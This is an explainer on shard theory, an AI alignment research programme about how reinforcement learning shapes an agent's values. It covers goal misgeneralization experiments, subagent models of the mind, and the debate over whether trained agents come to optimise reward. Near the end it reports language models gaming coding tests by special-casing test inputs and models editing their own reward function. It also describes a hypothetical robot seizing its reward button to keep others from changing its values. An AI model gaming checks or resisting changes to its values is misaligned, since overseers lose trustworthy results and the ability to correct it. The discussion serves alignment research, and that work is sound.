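# Shard theory: how reinforcement learning might form values

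## Reward, policies and the question shard theory asks

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the ends their makers intend. Its proponents want to know which values a system that learns from reward holds when training is over, and how the rewards it received produced them. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith set out the idea in *Shard Theory*, twelve essays posted on the internet forum LessWrong between July and December 2022, and David Udell wrote a separate overview. Pope was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University and Turner a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They apply the theory to people as well as to artificial networks, because they think people also acquire values largely through reinforcement. They take their vocabulary from reinforcement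 learning, and they dispute two older ideas: that an agent maximises one quantity, and that alignment divides neatly into two problems.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward according to a rule its designers chose. A game-playing agent might see the pixels on a screen, press a button, and receive 10 points when its character touches a coin. Training produces a policy, a function that maps the agent's observations to probabilities over its available actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

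A training step changes those parameters a little. The simplest of the policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly, lets the agent act for a while, adds up the reward that followed each action, and applies this rule:

new θ = θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action *a* on observing *s*, R for the reward that followed, and α for the step size. The last term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more probable. Suppose an agent at a fork in a corridor has one parameter for left and one for right, and computes the probability of each turn by exponentiating its parameter and dividing by the sum of the two exponentials. Both parameters start at zero, so each turn has probability one half. The agent goes left and receives a reward of 1. With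 α also at 1 (far larger than anyone would use), the left parameter moves to 0.5 and the right one to −0.5, and the probability of turning left rises to about 73 per cent. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 27 per cent, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing. Reward therefore acts as a multiplier on the update, and Turner drew large conclusions from this in July 2022.

An algorithm of this kind is model-free, because it doesn't predict what the environment will do next. A model-based algorithm learns a world model, which predicts what the agent's actions will lead to, and uses it for planning. It generates candidate sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes, and carries out the sequence with the best score. The model-free agent at the fork turns left because it has been rewarded for turning left before, whereas a model-based agent turns left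 because it predicts something good down the left corridor. If the model-based agent sees someone carry that thing to the right, it can go right without first having to be rewarded for it.

The two labels describe the algorithm but leave open what a large network learns. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a network might learn to run its own planning algorithm because planning helps with the task, although no programmer put one there. Shard theorists have in mind both such networks and brains, where simple training has produced a good deal of internal machinery, including a world model.

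### The agent as a maximiser

Decision theorists usually describe a rational agent as the maximiser of one utility function, which Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, defines as "an ordering over possible worlds, subject to some consistency conditions". One such condition is transitivity, which requires an agent that ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa to rank tea above cocoa. If it ranked cocoa above tea instead, it would pay a little for each swap and end up with the cup it started with. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent needs numbers as well as an order. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest sum. It uses the same utility function in every situation, and that function covers everything it cares about.

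Talking to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope argued that this picture doesn't explain why people who want to stay fit sometimes hide the Oreos from themselves. If such a person had fixed utilities for eating an Oreo and for fitness, he said, those would already determine how much to eat, and hiding the packet would only deprive the person of information.

The example is evidence against only the simplest version of the theory. A defender can reply that resisting a visible biscuit is unpleasant and include that unpleasantness in the utility function. This repair works, but it makes utility depend on what is in view, and a few more repairs like it would leave little of the claim that one fixed scale governs the person's choices.

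### Outer alignment, inner alignment and goals that misgeneralise

Alignment researchers commonly split their problem in two, using terms from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment is the task of choosing a training objective, such as a reward function, that matches what the programmers want. Inner alignment is the task of getting the trained system to pursue that objective. The second task is separate because training checks behaviour only in the situations it includes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so the agent might learn either goal. The difference would show in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

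"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines inner alignment only for a system that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally through options such as plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does no such search. The paper also assumes that internal search gives a system a coherent objective, though it concedes in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. Shard theorists begin to disagree at about this point, since they do not expect a trained network to contain a single objective that could be compared with the reward function. In the title of the last of the twelve essays, Turner objects to separating inner from outer alignment at all, which in his view turns "one hard problem into two extremely hard problems".

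Goal misgeneralization is a failure of inner alignment in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, and touching it was the only source of reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies and ran to the far end, but they generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result.

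"Go right" does not fully describe what the agents had learned. Even agents that had never encountered a displaced coin in training missed displaced coins less often than an agent that could not see coins would have, so the coin apparently still influenced them. The network's actor, which chooses actions, favoured a direction, while its critic, which estimates future reward, had come to value a location. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, and shard theory's main laboratory test later used a maze-solving network of this kind.

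Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stressed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that none of this depends on a faulty reward function. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following while negative rewards piled up, even though it could observe those rewards. When they instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. An agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, and the agent that competently followed the wrong bot scored much lower.

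Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a model-based policy in which the component that scores predicted outcomes has a systematic bias. Making the policy's world model more accurate can make matters worse, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

In all these experiments, the researchers infer a goal from behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire. Langosco and colleagues allow that other objectives, such as heading for a tall wall at the end of the level, could explain what their agents did, although further tests favoured "move right". The results show that a correct reward can produce a competent agent that does the wrong thing, but they leave open what form the learned goal takes inside the network,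 which is the question shard theory tries to answer.

### Which values follow from which rewards?

In another experiment from Shah and colleagues, an agent on a small grid gained a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and others in episodes of 200 steps, which often ended with no monsters left. Tested over 200 steps, the agents trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the last monster had disappeared, and gathered fewer apples as a result. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes. The reward rule was the same for all of them, so nobody could have predicted from the rule alone which agents would hoard shields, though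 someone who also knew their training history might have been able to.

Shard theory generalises this by asking which values a learner ends up with, given its history of rewards. Udell calls this history a reinforcement schedule. It pairs states of the world with reinforcement events, the moments when reward strengthens or weakens computations inside the learner. The aim is to predict specific values from the schedule before looking at the trained agent. Udell mentions two competing answers. In one, the learner adopts a single goal, more or less at random, from those that fit the training data. In the other, it always ends up aiming at reinforcement itself.

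According to shard theory, the learner acquires many values, each tied to particular circumstances. Reward strengthens the computations that just led to it, making them more likely to run again on similar inputs. Over many similar rewards, this builds a shard, which is a set of computations that influence decisions and activate in certain contexts. On this view, the person with the Oreos has often eaten biscuits on seeing them, and so has a shard that activates when a biscuit is visible and pushes towards eating it. Other rewards, in other settings, have formed shards that activate during thoughts about health or about what sort of person to be. While the packet is out of view, the biscuit shard is inactive, and the health shards push towards keeping the packet out of sight so that it stays inactive. None of these shards aims at reward. In the AXRP interview, Pope called reward "the chisel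 that shapes those values", meaning that it is not itself one of them.

Context here means the inputs that reach a circuit inside the agent, and Pope counts the agent's own current thoughts among them. Filan raised his own veganism as a difficulty, since an abstract principle rather than taste decides what he orders, even with the menu in front of him. Pope replied that Filan was unusual in this, and tentatively suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry among their beliefs, which can lead them to apply a moral principle in unfamiliar situations. If the context of a value can be as wide as "any meal", then contextual and general values differ only in degree, and the theory needs to explain how wide a given history of rewards will make that context.

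### A theory in forum essays

Nearly all of this work appeared as posts on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* entry, a wiki page last edited in January 2026, lists supporting and critical posts, only a few of which announce research papers. Outside the forum, CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) covers the central essay in a single paragraph. No referee required fixed definitions, objections appear in comment threads and rival posts, and the proponents do not always agree with one another. For example, Pope contrasts the theory with expected utility, while Udell regards shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent too small to store all of it. Udell expects shards that bargained perfectly to behave together much like a maximiser.

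Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, concluded that it is a mistake to ask whether one agrees with shard theory, because it is "a bag of related claims" that should be judged separately. For example, the claim that reward need not become an agent's goal could be true even if values did not come in contextual pieces. Udell wrote in August 2022 that the attempt to develop shard theory would probably not succeed, but he justified the effort because competing theories had little support either.

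## Before 2022: theories of a mind made of parts

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists described the mind as made of competing parts long before 2022, and some readers later complained that little in shard theory was new. Some economists gave the parts the foresight and interests of whole people, while the computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought each part should be too simple to have a mind. Few of these writers tried to explain how a person develops these particular parts and not others, which is the question shard theorists put first.

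### Selves that disagree about the future

Pope's hidden Oreos resemble a story that the economist Richard Thaler tells about a dinner party. His guests were filling up on cashews, and they were pleased when he took the bowl away, although any of them could have stopped eating. In an essay for the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Thaler explains their pleasure with a model that he and Hersh Shefrin presented in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981). The model treats a person as an organisation, with a farsighted planner who cares about the person's whole life and a myopic doer who cares only about the present. Their relationship is much like that between a firm's owners and its managers, and the planner can use the same remedies as an owner. It can make the doer's better choices more attractive, or it can impose rules that take the worse choices away, as Thaler did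 with the cashews.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in a background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, describes the people in this model as able to compute an optimal plan but not always able to carry it out. This difficulty affects saving, one of the applications in the 1981 paper. Someone with perfect self-control could respond to a compulsory pension by saving less elsewhere, so their total saving would stay much the same. In the planner-doer model, a pension can raise total saving because the doer cannot spend money that is locked away.

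Shard theorists accept the inner conflict and the remedy that Thaler and Shefrin describe, but they use the word "planner" differently. They mean the machinery that searches for plans, which has no long-term interests of its own. On their account, earlier rewards produced both the concern for health and the appetite for biscuits. Thaler and Shefrin instead assume the preferences of planner and doer, which is reasonable in a theory of saving but doesn't explain where those preferences come from.

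The psychiatrist George Ainslie manages without a planner. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that self-control requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. He starts from the way people discount rewards that lie in the future:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the value of the reward now, A its size, D the delay, and k a measure of the person's impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, staying out late on Friday is worth 55 at the time, and waking up fresh is worth 100 a day later. A week beforehand, the late night is worth 55/8, or about 6.9, and the fresh morning 100/9, or about 11.1, so the person plans to go home early. On Friday night, the late night is worth 55 and the fresh morning 100/2, or 50, so the person stays out. The preference reverses about five hours before the choice.

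Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. Someone who halves the value for each day will also choose 55 over 50 on Friday, but would have ranked the two options the same way a week earlier, because the passage of time alone never changes how an exponential discounter ranks options.

Ainslie's hyperbolic discounter can still go home early by treating tonight's choice as a precedent for later Fridays. Over three Fridays, staying out adds up to 55 + 6.9 + 3.7, or about 65.5, while going home adds up to 50 + 11.1 + 6.3, or about 67.4. Ainslie describes this as bargaining between a person's successive selves. Tonight's self gives up staying out because a lapse would lead later selves to lapse too. The bargain can fail whenever the person finds a reason to count tonight as an exception.

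Ainslie's account, like shard theory, explains why someone's preferences shift without new information. But Ainslie's selves all want the same things and disagree only because they are at different distances in time from getting them. Shards push for different things, and they respond to more than delay. An Oreo in a closed cupboard is only seconds further away than one on the table, so the discount curve alone predicts that it will be almost as tempting. Shard theory predicts that seeing the biscuit makes a large difference. A defender of Ainslie could reply that the sight arouses appetite, but this adds a second mechanism to the curve.

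### Parts without minds

Minsky (1986), in *The Society of Mind*, proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, each of which can only do some simple thing "that needs no mind or thought at all". He called them agents, although they are closer to subroutines than to the agents of reinforcement learning. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder turns on Begin, Add and End, and Add in turn calls on Find, Get and Put. If someone knocks the tower over, Builder starts again, so it seems to want a tower. But Minsky held that a mechanism has a goal only if it contains a description of a desired state and persists in reducing the difference between that state and the present situation. Builder contains no description of a tower, so it has no goal in this sense.

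Shard theorists similarly distinguish reflexive shards from agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically across many contexts. Because both count as shards, a tendency to reach for a biscuit on seeing one may qualify even if it involves no picture of a future in which the biscuit has been eaten.

Minsky proposed that the longer an agent's subordinates disagree, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. He called this the "Principle of Noncompromise." Suppose Builder is still adding blocks when another agent, Wrecker, is ready to smash the tower. Their dispute weakens Play-with-Blocks, the agent above them, and then Play, until Eat or Sleep takes over. Minsky thought that agents this small could not know enough to negotiate, although larger groups of them might. If they could negotiate, Wrecker might wait for one more block in return for a louder crash. LessWrong's *Shard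 Theory* entry similarly predicts bargaining between shards in large networks, where single shards can be quite intelligent.

Minsky had also built a machine, the Snarc, that learned by reinforcement, and its failures bear directly on shard theory. The machine's forty agents were wired together more or less at random. After each success, a reward signal made every agent more likely to arouse again whichever agents it had just aroused. The Snarc quickly learned to find its way through simple mazes while avoiding a predator, but it never learned hard tasks such as building towers or playing chess. In a complicated maze, a typical agent would suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at another. Reward strengthened both, and the effects cancelled out. Rewarding only the last few moves limited the machine to short problems, while rewarding earlier moves as well strengthened more of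 the mistakes and erased what it had learned before.

This is the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which computations were responsible for a reward and changing them. Policy-gradient methods partly solve it. Each update depends on what the agent was observing at the time, so a large network can learn to use the same component differently in different contexts. A late reward still strengthens any bad moves that came before it, so it takes many attempts for the good moves to be strengthened more. Minsky also pointed out that an animal must do something before anyone can reward it for doing it. Policy-gradient methods have the same limit, so a learner's values will depend partly on what it happened to try.

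Minsky's theory of memory comes closer to the idea of a shard than his agents do. He proposed that when a person solves a problem, a "K-line" attaches itself to the agents active at the time, and activating the K-line later arouses the same agents again. He repeated a student's comparison with someone who repairs a bicycle with red paint on their hands, which marks every tool they use, so that next time they can pick out the red tools. Like a shard, a K-line is a tendency that forms through success and can be reactivated in similar circumstances. But it brings back a way of working, and Minsky did not present it as a preference for one outcome over another.

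He also warned that if people could seize control of their pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything, and "that would be the end of everything". Shard theorists doubt that a learner with this power would necessarily want to use it.

### Bids and options

Some animals choose between actions by something very like bidding. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select what an animal does next. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, different regions of the pallium (which corresponds to the cerebral cortex in mammals) specialise in tracking prey, clinging to a rock or fleeing from predators. Each region gathers information about the lamprey's surroundings and internal state, and sends a signal to the striatum, which receives most of the input to the basal ganglia. The more valuable the behaviour appears at that moment, the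 stronger the signal, so the sight of a predator produces a strong signal for flight and a weak one for nest-building. The basal ganglia inhibit all of these regions by default, because the animal cannot flee and build at the same time. They then lift the inhibition from the region with the strongest signal, and that region takes control of the muscles.

A shard's bid also varies with context, but it pushes for or against a plan, and several shards can influence the same plan without any one winning outright. The lamprey makes bidding biologically plausible. It offers much less support for the claim that reward creates the bidders, since a lamprey could inherit most of its tendency to flee.

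Researchers in reinforcement learning divided up behaviour because an agent that chooses every small movement separately must plan over very long sequences. In *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999), Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh let the agent choose among "options" instead. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. "Walk to the door" might start anywhere in a room and stop at the threshold. Its value is the reward the agent collects on the way plus the value of the state where it ends, with a discount for each step. If the threshold is worth 10, the walk takes three steps and earns no reward, and each step multiplies value by 0.9, the option is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

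Options resemble shards in that the agent's state determines which are available and reward determines which it uses. But all options serve one reward function, and the agent ranks them on one scale of value. An option is in effect a skill, whereas shard theorists think reward can also produce lasting preferences about which outcomes to pursue, and they do not assume that a single scale underlies those preferences.

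### Subagents on LessWrong

On the forum itself, Eliezer Yudkowsky had distinguished what causes a preference from what the preference is for in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), an essay that the *Shard Theory* entry lists. Natural selection favoured a liking for sugar and fat because calories were scarce and eating them helped people survive and reproduce. People today still like sugar and fat even when these harm them, and they don't eat them in order to have more descendants. Shard theorists likewise distinguish reward from the values it produces. They are more cautious about other comparisons between evolution and reinforcement learning, since selection changes genomes over generations, whereas reward changes one learner during its life. Pope titled an August 2022 essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*.

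John Wentworth came to the subject from decision theory, wanting to know whether an agent could behave consistently without a utility function. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines someone who will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. This person's preferences are incomplete, which differs from indifference because an indifferent person would make either trade if it were free. The preferences contain no cycle like the one through tea, coffee and cocoa, so nobody can profit from this person through a series of trades. Yet no single set of utilities describes them, because equal utilities would mean indifference and unequal ones would mean a willingness to trade in one direction.

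These preferences can be described as those of a committee with two members. One cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and each can veto any exchange. Each pizza has a pair of utilities, one for each member: (0, 0) for plain cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both toppings. The committee accepts an exchange that raises at least one number and lowers neither, so it will add toppings but never trade pepperoni for mushroom, which would lower the first number. Wentworth argues that committees of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, and that a finite number of members is enough when there are finitely many options.

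The argument also covers preferences that depend on history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different internal states, so the committee model still applies. Because people's choices depend on their past, he conjectured that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers.

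One reader objected that people who talk about subagents usually mean something more substantial than incomplete preferences. Wentworth granted that a system can behave like a committee without being built as one. He guessed that evolution would still tend to build committees, because it could then try out many variations without producing wasteful cycles. His argument left out uncertainty. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) later argued that a committee's members would do better to agree to give up some of their vetoes.

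Such a committee has trouble explaining why someone would hide the Oreos, because the member who wants biscuits is always present and would veto it. If that member's vote depended on what was in view, it would behave much like a shard. Lawrence Chan, writing as LawrenceC, noted this difference in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), and added that shards need not be rational agents and by default do no planning of their own. He gives the example of a baby with a shard for juice. If remembering the taste of juice has often led the baby to plans that ended in juice, reinforcement will make the shard bring up that memory at useful moments. If the baby has never tried picturing the juice pouch, the shard is no more likely to prompt that than any other untried move, even if it would work better. A subagent that wanted juice and could plan would look for the better method.

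Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of LessWrong posts on subagents, replied that his subagents were much like this. In his account, they send competing bids to a mechanism that picks a winner, partly by reinforcement learning and partly by which subagents have predicted well in the past. Some pursue goals, while others are "habitual" and mostly carry out strategies that reward has strengthened. He also described how behaviour could look purposeful without any planning. If anger often leads to harm, reward may strengthen a rule that replaces anger with confusion, and an observer might then conclude that part of the person wants to suppress anger. LawrenceC agreed that this was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had been thinking of, though he found "habitual subagents" an odd phrase. Sotala said he had drifted towards "subsystems" and "parts" for the same reason.

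After that exchange, the clearest remaining difference is where the parts come from. Sotala's bidding mechanism can work with parts of any origin. In shard theory, as LawrenceC summarizes it, genes fix only the rewards, the learning algorithm and a few reactions to stimuli, so a baby that obeys authority must have learned this from the rewards it received. An elaborate preference that wasn't learned this way would be a serious problem for shard theory, but Sotala or Minsky could accept it with little change to their theories.

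## July 2022: reward shapes the agent and need not be its goal

Minsky's Snarc received a reward signal after every success, but no part of the machine represented that signal or aimed at it. Turner thought modern agents were more like the Snarc in this respect than most researchers assumed. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), an essay that grew out of conversations with Pope, he predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not end up caring mainly about reward. He also objected to treating a reward function as a utility function, as if each number measured how good an outcome was. He saw reward as a means of changing the network, and suggested calling it the "cognition-updater" because "reward" sounds like something the agent must enjoy.

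Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns the agent's choices, so an agent can satisfy it without representing reward internally.

His main example is a person who goes out for pizza after work. On the way, the person thinks it will be fun to see friends and notes that the shop is nearby, and at the till they reach for their wallet. The taste of the pizza releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment makes many of these thoughts and movements more likely in similar situations. None of the thoughts was about reward, so the event does little to make the person seek reward itself.

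### One rewarded grab

The update rule given earlier for a single action comes from REINFORCE, one of the two algorithms that Turner names. (The other, PPO, also limits how far one update can move the policy.) For an episode with several steps, REINFORCE applies the rule

new θ = θ + α · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

As before, θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the step size, and ∇ log π for the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. The observation and action at step t of the episode are sₜ and aₜ, and Σₜ sums over all the steps. Gₜ replaces R. It is the return, meaning all the reward that arrives from step t onwards, usually with a discount for delay. Reward enters the rule only through Gₜ, and the agent doesn't observe it unless the designers include it in the observations.

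LawrenceC's baby, with its shard for juice, can serve as a very small policy. The baby either grabs or doesn't, with probability

P(grab) = sigmoid(w₁ · juice visible + w₂ · adult present)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. Each feature equals 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and the two weights w₁ and w₂ are the parameters. For this policy the gradient works out neatly. After a grab with return G, each weight changes by

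α · G · (1 − p) · x

where p is the probability that the baby gave to grabbing and x is the value of that weight's feature. Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5 everywhere. With juice and an adult both present, the baby happens to grab and gets a reward of 1. With α at 1, each weight rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. The table gives the probability of grabbing before and after this event. The last column shows what happens if the baby later grabs near the adult when there is no juice, and receives a reward of −1.

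| Situation | At the start | After the rewarded grab | After the later punished grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice and adult | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Juice alone | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Adult alone | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The baby now has a rudimentary shard. It grabs more often in situations that share features with the one in which it succeeded, and no more often than before when those features are absent. If the adult had been out of the room, x would have been 0 for that feature and w₂ would not have changed. But how narrow the context is depends on which features are available. Most networks also include a constant term that is always on. Here that term would also have gained 0.5, making the baby more likely to grab even with nothing in front of it.

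The update gave half of the credit to the adult, who may have had nothing to do with the juice. More rewarded grabs with juice alone would raise w₁ and leave w₂ unchanged. Grabbing near the adult for a reward of 0 would change neither weight, because this rule multiplies the update by the return. Many practical algorithms first subtract the expected reward, so a grab that earned less than expected would lower both weights. The mistaken credit lasts until some experience separates the two features, as the punished grab does. Training rarely or never separated the coin from the right-hand end of the level for the CoinRun agents, and they kept running right.

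The policy has one term for juice and one for adults but none for seeking reward, and if the rewards stopped, the baby would keep grabbing as before.

Turner's original essay claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general statement about policy gradients, and said instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The baby example shows how the two claims differ. Suppose the baby is wary of adults, so that w₂ is −1, and it sees an adult but no juice. It grabs with probability 0.27. If it grabs by chance and gets a reward, w₂ rises by 0.73 to −0.27. The reward has weakened the active computation, which discouraged grabbing. In this small model, a weight changes only if it is active, but the update moves it in whichever direction makes the rewarded action more probable.

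### When the agent has thoughts about reward

The baby's policy has no term for reward because reward is not one of its inputs. If we add a third feature, equal to 1 whenever the baby expects a reward, the first successful grab raises that feature's weight by 0.5 as well. After that, expecting a reward is enough on its own to raise the probability of grabbing to 0.62. Turner accepts that if the person in his example had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and he describes this as a path towards becoming a reward optimizer. Even then, credit assignment would also strengthen the thoughts about the shop and the friends.

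He replies that an agent early in training has no particular reason to think about reward. He imagines a robot learning to put away rubbish in a room with blue walls. The robot could in principle act on the thought "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue", and reward would strengthen that thought as readily as a thought about reward, but nobody expects the robot to end up caring about blue walls. By the time the robot can understand what reward is, its habits of collecting rubbish will be well established.

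In the comments, Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, suggested how an agent might still come to think of pursuing reward. Suppose the designers feed the reward to the agent as an input. A curious agent notices that its behaviour affects the number and wonders whether to try to increase it. Even if it decides against this, Dai argued, a small change that made it decide in favour would bring more reward, so training would push it that way. Pope answered that policy-gradient methods do not look ahead like this. An agent that never tries to increase the number cannot be rewarded for trying.

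Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, objected that if some parameter already governs how hard the agent works for reward, the gradient on that parameter will surely point upwards. Turner appealed to gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early leaves little gradient for later ones. The baby's update rule has the same effect. Suppose many rewarded grabs have raised w₁ to 5, so that the baby grabs visible juice with probability 0.993. A reward feature that becomes active at this point gains only 1 − p, or about 0.007, from each grab, where it would once have gained 0.5.

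This protects the agent only where its old habits already get the reward. If the juice moves out of reach and pressing a button starts to produce the reward instead, (1 − p) is large again, and the reward feature can grow quickly as soon as the baby presses the button. So Turner and Pope's argument depends on the agent not trying the button, or at least not trying it early. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing the button would do.

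### Selection for reward

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on training AI from human feedback, objected on different grounds. Gradient descent selects for policies that get a lot of reward. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy like "choose the actions I expect to lead to reward" will tend to do better than "try to complete the task", so training should come to favour it.

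Turner had anticipated part of this. Like Yudkowsky, he pointed out that people mostly don't care about their genetic fitness, but he used this to show that selecting for something is not enough to produce an agent that wants it. He added that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. In the mazes with red doors, for example, training would favour agents that seek doors or red things as much as agents that seek reward.

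He also rejected an appeal to theorems proving that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms converge to the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of each state's estimated value and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current state, and the agent would travel there to take it. But an agent that learns from experience has such a guarantee only if it tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

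Christiano replied that incomplete exploration leads to a goal of completing the task only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI that learns from human ratings, which can almost always score slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate highest. Reward and task completion then differ slightly in nearly every episode, and the AI needs no special exploration to discover the difference. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, countered that other pressures in training, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, might still favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

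Turner's points show that we can't conclude an agent wants reward just because training selects for reward. They don't show that reward optimizers are unlikely under the conditions Finnveden describes, which are much closer to how companies train language models than a maze with red doors is. A shard theorist could still say that many separate habits, such as flattery in one context and false confidence in another, would earn the extra reward without any general interest in ratings. Whether training produces separate habits or a general interest depends partly on how varied the training is. Turner himself noted in 2022 that if an agent were trained on both mazes and sonnets, every task might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while strengthening task-specific skills only in that task's narrow context.

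Turner also argues that a capable agent will protect the values it already has. The robot that cares about tidy rooms predicts that pressing its reward button would strengthen button-pressing and that it would then stop clearing up rubbish, so it doesn't press. He gives the same explanation for why people mostly avoid stimulating their own reward circuits. Pope added that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone else from using it to change its values. The argument applies only to an agent that already cares about something other than reward and can foresee the effects of its own training, so it doesn't apply to the baby in the example, who meets neither condition.

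### Agents that plan

In 2022 Turner thought that the key lessons also held for model-based agents, but in September 2023 he added a note to the essay saying that it addresses model-free policy gradients. This is a large restriction. If programmers build an agent to generate plans and carry out whichever has the highest predicted reward, it optimises predicted reward by design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches for the moves most likely to lead to a win, and its reward also measures winning.

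The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2024 that the restricted claim also fails, because a model-free algorithm can train a network to do model-based learning internally. In his example, the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling the left lever. It has stored a successful action, which is how the researcher Beren Millidge had interpreted shards in general. The experimenter could instead train a recurrent network, which has a memory, and feed it the history of its rewards while swapping them between the levers from time to time. With its weights frozen, this network will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then change to the other. It has learned to treat a run of zeros as evidence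 that the rewards have been swapped.

In this game, getting reward is the whole task, so we can't tell from the network's behavior whether it would choose reward over completing a task. But it is evidence that policy gradients can produce a system that keeps track of where reward is and goes there, which the baby's two weights cannot do. Gwern also pointed out the reverse, that a planner that uses a lot of compute can train a rule that imitates it using less. The training algorithm alone therefore doesn't determine what kind of agent results, so a shard theorist also has to look at the environment and the network.

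Seth Herd, who has worked on the neuroscience of human decisions, went further and argued that reward is the target for any sufficiently smart agent that plans. People sacrifice themselves for others and say they would refuse a machine that gave them perfect simulated experiences, but Herd thinks this is because they optimise predicted reward badly. A person who imagines entering the machine also imagines the family left behind, and that vivid thought outweighs all the pleasures to come. He thinks a better reasoner would pursue reward more strictly. He was unsure how anyone could test this on people, and the explanation could fit almost any choice.

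### Is reward hacking evidence?

By 2025, language models trained on coding tasks often gamed their tests. A model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some took it as proof that Turner was wrong.

Turner replied in December 2025 that the term covers two things. In specification gaming, the AI finds an unintended way of producing work that scores well. In reward optimization, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. He had argued only against expecting reward optimization, and he thought nearly everything researchers had observed was specification gaming. When Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, Claude edited it in a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

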